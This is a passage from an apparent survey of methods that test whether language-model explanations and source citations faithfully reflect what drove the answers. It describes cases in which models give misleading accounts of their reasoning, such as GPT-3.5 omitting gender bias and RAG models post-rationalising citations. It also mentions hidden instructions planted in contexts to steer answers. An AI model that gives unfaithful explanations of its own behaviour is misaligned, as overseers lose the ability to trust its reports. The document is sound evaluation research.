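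To test the rankings, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts until 20% of the tokens were gone. They plotted the change in output as they did so and measured the area under the curve, which is larger if the early removals have large effects. They used two sets of news articles for summarisation, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and SQuAD for questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. C-LIME and L-SHAP beat PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that scores spans of tokens, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The widest gap was for Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, where L-SHAP scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. Leave-one-out scored 54.9 there and was also close behind in most other cases, so the more elaborate estimates added fairly little.

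The researchers also asked two models to explain their own summaries. Each model received its summary and the article, divided into numbered parts, and ranked the parts that had mattered most. The table gives the areas under the curve.

| Model and articles | Output measure | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B, XSUM | Log-probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
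| Granite 3.3 8B, XSUM | Text only | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | Text only | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, CNN/Daily Mail | Log-probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, CNN/Daily Mail | Text only | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/Daily Mail | Text only | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

C-LIME scored highest in every comparison, but masking methods usually have an advantage on masking tests, and the models had to predict the effects of removal without testing them. DeepSeek-V3, the much larger of the two models, still nearly matched C-LIME on CNN/Daily Mail, which is more impressive than the scores alone suggest. The comparison also lacks a random ranking, so we can't tell how far above chance any of the self-explanations were.

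### Predicting the effect of many removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds text that supports a statement, while contributive attribution finds text that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a contributive method should find that sentence, but a corroborative method may find nothing because nothing in the context supports the claim. Only contributive attribution explains the model's behaviour, so a faithfulness test should examine that kind.

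ContextCite removes a random half of the sentences, on average, and computes the probability of the original answer. It repeats this for other random selections, then fits a simple model, called a surrogate, that predicts the probability from which sentences remain. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ remains and 0 otherwise, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the original answer. The surrogate is

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

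and the weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of sentence $i$. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter to any one statement. This lets ContextCite manage with few runs. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, it used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences and traced the answer to two of them.

Removing half the document at a time helps with repeated evidence. Suppose, as before, that support for an answer is either 1 or 0, and that two sentences either state the same cause or each give one of two necessary facts. An ordinary linear fit to the four possible combinations gives these scores:

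| Score for each sentence | Cause stated twice | Both facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Linear fit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear fit gives credit to both copies of a repeated fact, while leave-one-out gives credit to neither. However, the fit doesn't distinguish a spare copy from a necessary fact. It also describes the model's behavior with half a document, which may differ from its behavior with the whole one. C-LIME stays closer to the original prompt, but repetition distorts its scores more easily.

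Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attributions with two metrics. One, the top-$k$ log-probability drop, measures how much the log-probability of the original answer falls when the tester removes the $k$ sentences with the highest attribution scores.

The linear datamodeling score tests the whole set of weights. The tester removes random sets of sentences, adds up the weights of those that remain, and checks whether these sums rank the resulting probabilities correctly:

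$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\{f(v_j)\},\ \Big\{\sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big\}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation and $v_{ji}$ is 1 if sentence $i$ remained in trial $j$. This resembles the agreement condition Guide Labs proposed, except that the attribution has to predict only the order of the effects, not their size.

With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, semantic similarity and leave-one-out on summaries and two question-answering datasets. Attention came close for Llama 3 8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini. As with MExGen, the scoring favours the method, since ContextCite learns from random removals and the second score also tests it on random removals. A better check uses a cause the tester already knows. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the context that controlled the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as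 the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence, but an instruction to ignore everything else is a very easy cause to find.

ContextCite can also explain a single sentence of the answer by scoring it given the sentences before it. This brings back prefix leakage, because those earlier sentences may contain information from a source that has been removed. Any reasoning written before the answer could contain it too.

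### Keeping or removing the selected sentences

Many commercial models return only text. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train two small networks to explain the responses of such models. One learns which prompt and response sentences go together, giving a low score, or "energy", to a good match. The other learns to select the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the response. Training takes 20,000 queries to the language model, and each explanation after that takes none. Their version of LIME needs 1,000 queries per prompt, so the new method needs fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

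The trained selector does not watch what happens when a sentence disappears. It learns mostly from which texts occur together, so it could easily pick a sentence that supports the output but did not cause it. The researchers therefore tested its selections by running the language model again. Let $x_S$ be the selected sentences, $y_T$ the chosen sentence of the response, and $F$ a measure of how well a new response preserves $y_T$. Then

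$$\text{sufficiency} = F(\text{LLM}(x_S),\ y_T), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = F(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\ y_T)$$

The faithfulness gap is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness. Both scores measure how much of the original output remains after text is removed, so a good explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, the opposite of how ERASER's scores are read.

Rezaee and colleagues prefer an entailment model for $F$. It gives the probability that the new response implies the old sentence, after discarding the verdict "neutral" and rescaling the other two:

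$$F_{\text{NLI}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{ent}}}}{e^{z_{\text{ent}}} + e^{z_{\text{con}}}}$$

where $z_{\text{ent}}$ and $z_{\text{con}}$ are the raw scores for entailment and contradiction. A second version takes the embedding similarity between the old sentence and the closest sentence in the new response.

The main test used WikiBio. The researchers turned the fact box from each Wikipedia biography into short sentences, such as "The debutyear is 1993", and told the model to write a biographical paragraph using only those facts. These are the entailment results:

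| Who selected the sentences | Llama 3.1 8B: kept | Removed | Gap | Gemma 2 9B: kept | Removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new method | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.800 | 0.572 | 0.228 |
| LIME, using text only | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.839 | 0.589 | 0.250 |
| The model itself | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | 0.714 | 0.425 | 0.289 |
| Random | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | 0.531 | 0.814 | −0.283 |

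Rezaee and colleagues report that their method beats the models' self-explanations. That holds for Llama, but Gemma's self-explanations had the largest gap in the Gemma half of the table. With embedding similarity, their gap fell to −0.065, so the same self-explanations can look excellent or useless depending on $F$.

The random row is also a weaker baseline than it seems. A random half of the sentences should have a gap near zero, because the selected half and the remaining half are interchangeable. The large negative gaps suggest the random selections were much smaller than half, so they kept little and removed little. A fair baseline would select as many sentences as the explanation does.

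Removing the selected sentences never brought the entailment score below 0.42 for either model. Rezaee and colleagues say that comprehensiveness "remains bounded" because models can write plausible text from memory, even though the prompt forbade it. This is probably part of the reason, since Wikipedia biographies are common training data. But the measure may also contribute. A new biography that omits a fact is neutral towards the old sentence, but the formula drops the neutral verdict and divides the probability between entailment and contradiction, so the score could well land near the middle.

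The models also didn't always follow the facts, even with the full prompt. The prompt for the baseball player Craig Paquette gave his birth date as 28 March 1969 and his debut year as 1993, but Llama wrote 1968 and 1992. No selection of sentences from the prompt can be sufficient for a date that the prompt contradicts. Scores for rerunning the full prompt would show how much this matters, but the results don't include them.

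### Removing sentences from the bridge passage

In the bridge example, the model gave cracked cables as the cause and explained, "I relied on the inspection report, not on the mayor." Suppose the tester removes the inspection sentence, the mayor's sentence and then both, and collects 100 answers to each version. These numbers are invented:

| Passage | Cracked cables | Some other structural fault | No reason given |
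|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the inspection sentence | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Without the mayor's sentence | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Without both | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The results support the first half of the explanation. The model never mentions cracked cables when the inspection sentence is removed, so that detail came from the sentence. The source of the broader idea of a structural fault is less certain, because the model sometimes gives that answer without the sentence. A test that counted any structural fault as the same answer would find a smaller effect than one that checked for cracked cables.

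The second half is harder to judge. Removing only the mayor's sentence changes nothing, as the explanation implies. But when the inspection sentence is missing, the mayor's warning about traffic raises the number of guesses from 10 to 30, perhaps because it suggests a long closure. The model can therefore use the mayor's remark as a clue. From these four conditions, the tester can't determine whether it did so with the complete passage, where the inspection report had already settled the matter, only that the answer didn't need the mayor's sentence.

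### Citations as explanations

Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation to cite a source for each claim. Software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model marks which passage each statement came from. Readers may reasonably take such a citation as the model's explanation of its own output. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a citation as faithful if the passage was retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. A citation that meets only the first two conditions is correct but unfaithful.

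For example, a model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write that, and then cite whichever passage matches. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The reader would see the same answer and citation if the model had used the passage.

To test for this, the researchers first had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources, answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset using five retrieved passages. They then copied a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, to the end of another passage and ran the model again. Adding a bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" to an unrelated passage gives the model no good reason to cite that passage. When the altered passage was a random one, the model cited it in 12% of the answers that repeated the phrase (116 of 936). The figure was 57% for passages the model had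 identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a missing control, in which they planted nothing. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four datasets. In one of their examples, the model correctly says that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cites the article about him. After they add the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gives the same answer and cites the cartoon. These are their results for Natural Questions:

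| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 |
| From a different question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 |
| Already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 |

The last row counts a citation anywhere in the answer. The model had cited all of those passages before the planting, so the 84% may include citations that would have appeared anyway. The same is true of the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for passages the model had already cited. Their 57% does not have this problem, because it covers passages the model had not cited at first. The drop from 57% to 14% probably reflects the different model, prompt and scoring, including Khan and Bhuyan's decision to count answers that did not repeat the planted words.

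The rate was also about 15% on HAGRID, 9% on QAMPARI and 3% on RAGTruth, which uses web pages instead of Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None was more faithful by this measure, although the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. The result is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on the citations.

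A citation that moves to the planted words probably depended on the wording rather than the evidence. This is a citation error, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have read about Ledger in the right article and then cited the wrong one. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) describes evidence that answering and citing can be separate processes. The evidence comes from *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which compared Llama 3.1 8B's internal processing when it was given relevant documents and when it was given irrelevant ones. According to the summary in *Cited but Unused*, shallow heuristics produce the citation in parallel with the answer.

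### Changing a fact to find where it came from

Abbas and colleagues test whether the answer itself came from the passages by changing a fact instead of removing it. If the passages date a treaty to 1848, the tester changes every 1848 to 1871 and asks again. An answer of 1871 must have come from the passages, and 1848 from memory. The tester has to change titles as well. When Abbas and colleagues forgot to, the model could still get the original date from them, and the apparent rate of answers from memory roughly doubled.

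Across five Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The rate was generally higher in larger Qwen models. In the four larger models tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

These rates depend on how far the tester moves the date. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% with a change of 2 to 5 years, 8.2% with 18 to 40 years and 16.3% with 120 to 200 years. The model may have been rejecting dates that looked absurd, and might have used the unaltered passage. In about a quarter of its records, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the altered date, stated the real one and objected to the source. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13% to 20%. Stronger models may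 detect the altered dates more often, which would make the results harder to interpret.

The usual automatic check on citations uses an entailment model to test whether the source supports the claim. It did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that no such check could work, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true of ordinary use, but it doesn't explain their result. After the edit, none of the passages contained the original date, so the cited passage contradicted the claim, and a good checker should have detected the contradiction. The checkers they tried seem to overlook changed numbers.

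The same labels can test removal methods. Abbas and colleagues measured how often each method's score correctly distinguished between a claim from memory and a claim from the passages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but that estimate is rough because it rests on only 35 claims from memory. Their explanation is that removing a passage reduces the support for every possible date at once, and the model can often recover the original date from another passage or from memory.

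The same Qwen model often used passages even when it could answer without them. It could produce 220 of the original values with no passages, but when the passages gave a different value, it followed them in 191 of those 220 cases.

### Reasons that no sentence contains

A closed-book question has no context to remove or change, so an explanation such as "I remembered that Paris is the capital" has to be tested another way.

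Removing an instruction from the prompt usually changes the task. MExGen leaves system prompts out of its attributions, and for question answering it leaves out the question too. This is sensible when the aim is to find evidence, but the scores then can't show whether the phrase "in one sentence" made the model drop an important caveat. Rezaee and colleagues do score the sentences of a request. In one example, a user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added, "Explain like I'm five." The model replied with a story about cookies. For one sentence of that reply, their method assigned the added instruction 0.82 of the influence, while GPT-4o-mini assigned it none and Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned it 0.20. Removing the instruction couldn't settle the disagreement, because it would change the request.

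Other reasons concern the context but don't correspond to any one sentence in it. A model might rely on one report over another because it is more recent, or leave out an allegation because no second source confirms it. In the bridge example, the model's explanation might be, "I ignored the mayor's remark because it didn't give a cause." Deleting the remark can't test that reason. The tester would have to rewrite it to include a cause and check whether the model then uses the remark.

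## Testing prose explanations by editing the input

The explanation "I relied on the inspection report, not on the mayor" gives a reason and a preference, but it doesn't list words in the input that a tester could hide. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a missing link between the explanation and the input. In most tests of prose explanations, the tester therefore starts by changing something in the input, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the edit. This way, the tester only has to work out whether the explanation refers to one known thing, rather than everything it refers to.

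### Inserting a word

Atanasova and colleagues insert one or more words into the input of a model that gives both a label and an explanation. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the input with the words $W$ inserted, $f$ the model's label, and $e'$ the explanation it gives for $x'$. The explanation fails if

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad W \cap e' = \varnothing$$

In one example, a model reads about a man in a black suit and has to label the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. When "blue" is inserted before "suit" in that sentence, it answers "contradiction" and explains, "A man is not a tall person." Inserting "blue" changed the label, but the explanation doesn't mention the colour.

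The researchers tested versions of T5, a small older model, on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI and on two other datasets. CoS-E has multiple-choice questions about common sense, and in ComVE the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense. For each example, they tried insertions from a trained editor as well as random adjectives and adverbs. For up to 37% of e-SNLI examples, 59% of CoS-E examples and 52% of ComVE examples, they found an insertion that changed the label but went unmentioned in the explanation. More attempts per example would find more failures, so these figures depend on how hard the tester searches and don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful.

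The test also doesn't directly check the first explanation in the example, that not all men are tall, because it examines the explanation of the edited input. An inserted word may change the label indirectly, by making the model give more weight to another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that this is rare, and argue that an explanation should mention the inserted word anyway because adding it changed the label.

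Their second test adapts sufficiency to prose by building a new input from the explanation and checking whether the model gives the same label. In one example, a model predicted "neutral" and generated the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the second follows from the first, so the stated reason wasn't enough for the original label. The method depends on explanations that follow templates. It worked for at most 45% of e-SNLI examples, and the researchers found no way to apply it to CoS-E.

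A free-text answer has no label to change, so the inserted-word test would need a different trigger. The tester could check whether the answer's claims change more often after an insertion than they do between reruns or after harmless rewordings. But many insertions carry over into the answer. If the tester inserts "slightly" before "cracked cables", the model may write that the cables were slightly cracked. The explanation "I relied on the inspection report" would then fail for omitting "slightly", even though it is true. Reconstruction has the opposite problem. An explanation that restates the answer, such as "The bridge closed because of cracked cables", would be sufficient for almost any model, because the model could just copy it.

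### Explanations that mention everything

A model can get a perfect score on the inserted-word test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because it then never omits the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 and proposed a test that also counts mentions of words that made no difference. They measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the model's label probabilities before and after it, $P$ and $Q$:

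$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left|P_j - Q_j\right|$$

In one example, inserting "joyous" before "horses" changed Llama 2 70B's prediction from "neutral" with 75% probability to "contradiction" with 94%, a distance of 0.70. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Using probabilities also avoids a problem with the original test, which would count a shift from 49% to 51% as a change but ignore one from 1% to 49%.

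The two tests can rank the same explanations very differently. These are results for Llama 2 70B when it answered before explaining. ECQA has the same kind of question as CoS-E, but the human explanations the model was imitating are longer.

| Dataset | Label changed but word not mentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

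ECQA looks best on the first measure and worst on the second. Its explanations repeat large parts of the question, so they usually mention the inserted word whether or not it affected the answer.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the test and applies it to 75 models from 13 families. This version, called phi, correlates two yes-or-no facts, whether the label changed and whether the explanation mentions the word. It accounts for 92% of the variance in the original correlation and doesn't need the model's probabilities, so testers can use it on commercial models.

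Correlation has its own bias, which depends on how often edits matter. Let $k$ be the number of insertions that changed the label divided by the number that didn't. Let $h$ be the share of the first group that the explanations mention and $g$ the share of the second. Then

$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h - g)}{\sqrt{(hk + g)\left[(1-h)k + (1-g)\right]}}$$

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 insertions and only 20 change the label, which is realistic for random words. These numbers are invented:

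| Explanations | Mentioned when the label changed | Mentioned when it didn't | Inserted-word score | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 50% | 0.27 |
| Comprehensive | 18 of 20 | 441 of 980 | 90% | 0.13 |
| Repeat the whole input | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 100% | No relationship |

The gap $h - g$ is 0.45 for both the concise and the comprehensive explanations, but phi is higher for the concise ones because needless mentions are much more common than omissions. If 980 of the insertions had changed the label and only 20 had not, the same mention rates would give a phi of 0.13 for the concise explanations and 0.20 for the comprehensive ones. This matters for generated text because most edits to a short document will change something in its summary. A tester who moved from labels to summaries might conclude that long explanations had become more faithful, when only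 the mix of edits had changed.

Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a third score, F-AUROC. They ask the model for explanations ranging from very concise to very comprehensive and plot $h$ against $g$ for each. The score is the area under the outline of these points, from 0.5 when mentions carry no information to 1 when they are perfect. The concise and comprehensive explanations in the table would together score about 0.8, regardless of how many edits mattered. This seems the fairest of the three scores, but a model could still do well without explaining anything. For instance, it could list only adjectives and adverbs, since the test inserts no other kinds of words.

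Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family on all of these scores. The researchers caution that a capable model trained to write plausible explanations could score well even if those explanations didn't describe how it reached its answers. Their tasks involve ordinary common sense, where the reasoning that people find plausible is probably also the reasoning that gets the right answer. Consistent with this, Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models' counterfactual edits also agreed better with the evidence people had marked.

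Matching words is a crude way to decide whether an explanation cites a detail, because it misses synonyms and counts a detail as cited even when the explanation calls it irrelevant. In the bridge example, "not on the mayor" would count as citing the mayor. Siegel and colleagues tried having language models judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors. Inserting one detail at a time also can't reveal a second reason that would have been sufficient on its own.

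For a free-text answer, the tester could sample answers before and after the edit, sort them by the claim they make, and compute the distance between the two sets of proportions. If every answer to the original bridge passage gave cracked cables as the cause, and after an edit 30% gave another structural fault and 70% gave no reason, the distance would be 1. Small samples would give a distance above zero even without an edit, so this also needs a resampling baseline. The phi version needs only a yes-or-no judgement of whether the claims changed, but someone has to decide which changes count.

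### Changing a concept

Explanations usually refer to concepts, such as a candidate's age, rather than single adjectives, so Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edit whole concepts in *Walk the Talk?*. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, citing age, skills and personal traits. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender.

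A second language model lists the concepts in each question, rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed, and judges which concepts each explanation treats as influential. Let $P(Y \mid x)$ be the distribution of the tested model's answers to question $x$, and let $x_{c \to c'}$ be the question after concept $C$ changes from $c$ to $c'$. The causal effect of $C$ is the average shift over the set $\mathcal{C}'$ of alternative values:

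$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{\text{KL}}\left(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\right)$$

The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of explanations, across the original and edited questions, that treat $C$ as influential. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE over the concepts in a question. A question may have only three or four concepts, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across the dataset.

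They tested 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses to each question. On the social bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest on both sets, in contrast to the trend with size in the 75-model study. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that better models give less faithful explanations. But it is consistent with the concern that the trend with size depends on tasks where the plausible reason is also the real one.

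The individual cases are more informative than the averages. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always said that it couldn't tell:

| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
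| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o explained its answers by saying that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who had asked for help. Training to avoid harmful judgements had probably affected the answer, but the explanation didn't mention this. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question even though wealth substantially affected its answers and its explanations almost never mentioned it. An auditor looking for bias would need to examine each concept as well as the score.

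The method relies on the second model, which sometimes made mistakes, and it can fail when concepts are correlated. It also needs a fixed set of options to compute CE. With a free-text answer, the tester could measure how often each claim appears across the 50 responses and how much that rate changes when the input is edited. This would give a separate effect for each claim, which is useful when one sentence of a summary depends on a concept and the others don't.

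### Choosing factors from a list

Restricting what the model can cite also makes explanations testable. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, September 2026), a study from the bank BNY, did this in two tasks. In one, models matched each invented client with one of 13 financial advisors, based on 18 details about the client. In the other, they rated the risk of prompts that each contained three or four risky passages, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models then ranked the three factors that had influenced them most.

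The researchers first let the models name factors in their own words. When they repeated the same request, the wording changed in 93% of positions for the advisor task and 86% for the risk task. With a fixed list of names, both rates fell to about 24%. Some of that drop comes only from eliminating paraphrases, but the researchers had to eliminate them to know which part of the input to change.

They scored each factor in two ways. Necessity is the share of three runs in which changing the factor changed the decision. Sufficiency is the share of three runs in which the decision stayed the same after they removed or hid all the other changeable details. The prompt had told the models to consider both questions when ranking the factors. These are averages over eight model settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, four of which were GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning:

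| Result | Advisors: necessity | Advisors: sufficiency | Risk: necessity | Risk: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the stated order and the scores | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor outscored the weakest named one | 57.6% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 8.9% |

The second row probably makes the explanations look worse than they were. For an advisor, it compares the highest of 15 scores with the lowest of three, and each score comes from only three runs, so an unnamed factor would often score higher by chance alone. The correlations, which don't have this problem, are modest. In the risk task, the models cited attempts to bypass safety rules more often than any other factor, although harmful requests had more effect on their ratings.

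With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 got better at choosing which factors to name. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order in which it named the factors did not improve as steadily.

For a free-text answer, necessity could be the share of runs in which a particular claim disappears, and sufficiency the share in which it survives. Adapting the method to prose explanations is harder, because Pawar and colleagues solved the mapping problem by removing the prose. Their method could test whether "inspection report" and "mayor" belong in a ranked list, but it couldn't test an explanation such as "I ignored the mayor's remark because it didn't give a cause."

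### Comparing the sources of the answer and the explanation

CC-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, avoids reading the explanation at all. It computes how much each input token contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation, and checks whether the two patterns are alike. The contributions are Shapley values. The Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ of input token $j$ for output token $t$ is the average change in the probability of $t$ when $j$ joins a set of other input tokens. The tester converts these to proportions and averages them over the $T$ tokens of the output:

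$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i \left|\phi_i^t\right|}, \qquad \text{CC-SHAP} = \cos\left(c^{\text{answer}}, c^{\text{explanation}}\right)$$

A score of 1 means that the model drew on the input in the same proportions for the answer and the explanation. Unlike the other tests, this one already works when the answer is a paragraph, because it doesn't depend on whether a label changed. But averaging over tokens can dilute the part of the answer that matters, as with log-probabilities. And although the tester doesn't have to design any edits, computing Shapley values involves masking random sets of tokens, which has all the usual problems of masking.

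There is also a reason to doubt that a faithful explanation must draw on the same input as the answer. Take two explanations for the bridge answer, with invented contributions:

| Part of the prompt | Answer | "I relied on the inspection report" | "I relied on the inspection report, not on the mayor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Inspection sentence | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mayor's sentence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
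| CC-SHAP | | 0.98 | 0.72 |

To write that it did not rely on the mayor, the model has to use the sentence that mentions the mayor. The longer explanation is more informative and may be entirely true, but it gets a lower score.

Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with earlier tests on 11 models and five tasks. Average CC-SHAP scores on three of the tasks ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, so the answers and explanations seldom drew on the input in similar ways. The earlier tests disagreed widely. On e-SNLI, 1% to 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 0% or 100% on most of the tests of written reasoning because it hardly reacted to the edits. CC-SHAP agreed most closely with the inserted-word test. These models are old, but the disagreement is between the tests, so it may persist with newer models.

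### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other. A model could produce its answers by one internal process and its explanations by another, and still keep the two consistent. They therefore call the tests measures of self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Establishing faithfulness would require looking inside the model, and even then it is unclear how similar the two processes would have to be.

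Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing one word changes the answer, the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context, and the tester can check whether the explanation reflects this. They also doubt that examining the model's internals is more reliable. One method for detecting when a model gives an answer it "knows" is false picked up many features unrelated to knowledge. They suggest both editing inputs and examining internals.

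The reply seems right for explanations that only state what the answer depended on, such as "I relied on the inspection report." A tester can check whether the answer depends on the report. But the reply doesn't cover claims about how the model used what it read. If the model wrote that it had weighed the two sources and judged inspectors more reliable, no pattern of changed answers would show that it had weighed them. The dispute is therefore partly about how much is being claimed in the explanation.

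Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, accept that self-consistency doesn't establish faithfulness, but show that tests can mismeasure even self-consistency. If an edit is too weak to justify a new answer, a model that keeps its answer isn't being inconsistent. They had a language model rate edits from 0, for no relevant change, to 3, for an edit that clearly supports a different option. In existing datasets of edited reasoning steps, more than half of the edits rated 0 or 1. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with a human annotator's. The distance between embeddings had almost no correlation with the human ratings, because a large change in meaning may be irrelevant to the question.

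Models also tended to change their answers after weak edits to the question, when they should have kept the same answers. A tester who edits a document should therefore include both edits that ought to change the answer and edits that ought not to, and judge which are which before running the model.

### Does the explanation support the answer?

A weaker requirement is that an explanation should support the answer it explains more than the alternative. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 failed to meet it. GPT-4 cited a hotel review's positive language both when asked to explain why the review was genuine and when asked to explain why it was fake.

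Their measure, called PEX, is the change in the model's log-odds for its answer $a$ over the opposite answer $\neg a$ when it reads the explanation $e$ along with the question $q$:

$$C(e) = \log\frac{M(a \mid q, e)}{M(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\neg a \mid q)}$$

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a review is genuine, and 60% after its own explanation is added to the input. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.41 − 2.20 = −1.79. The original answer is still more likely than the alternative, but the explanation counts as inconsistent because it lowered that answer's probability.

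Zhao and Daumé trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to detect fake reviews of hotels and products. By this measure, 62% of Yi-1.5's explanations were inconsistent, 75% of Llama 2's and 86% of Mistral's. These figures are surprisingly high, which may be partly due to the format. They had trained the models to judge a review alone, so adding a paragraph of analysis could have shifted the models' probabilities whatever it contained. Rankings of the explanations under three wordings of the prompt agreed only moderately, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.6.

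Consistency is a weaker property than faithfulness because an explanation can support an answer without reflecting how the model reached it. If a model guessed that the bridge had structural damage and then wrote a convincing explanation about the inspection, the explanation would score well on consistency. Training a model to raise this score rewards arguments that raise the model's own confidence in the answer. This is close to rewarding plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Zhao and Daumé found that such training also made explanations more useful to a second model learning to imitate the first, so it probably did more than make them persuasive.

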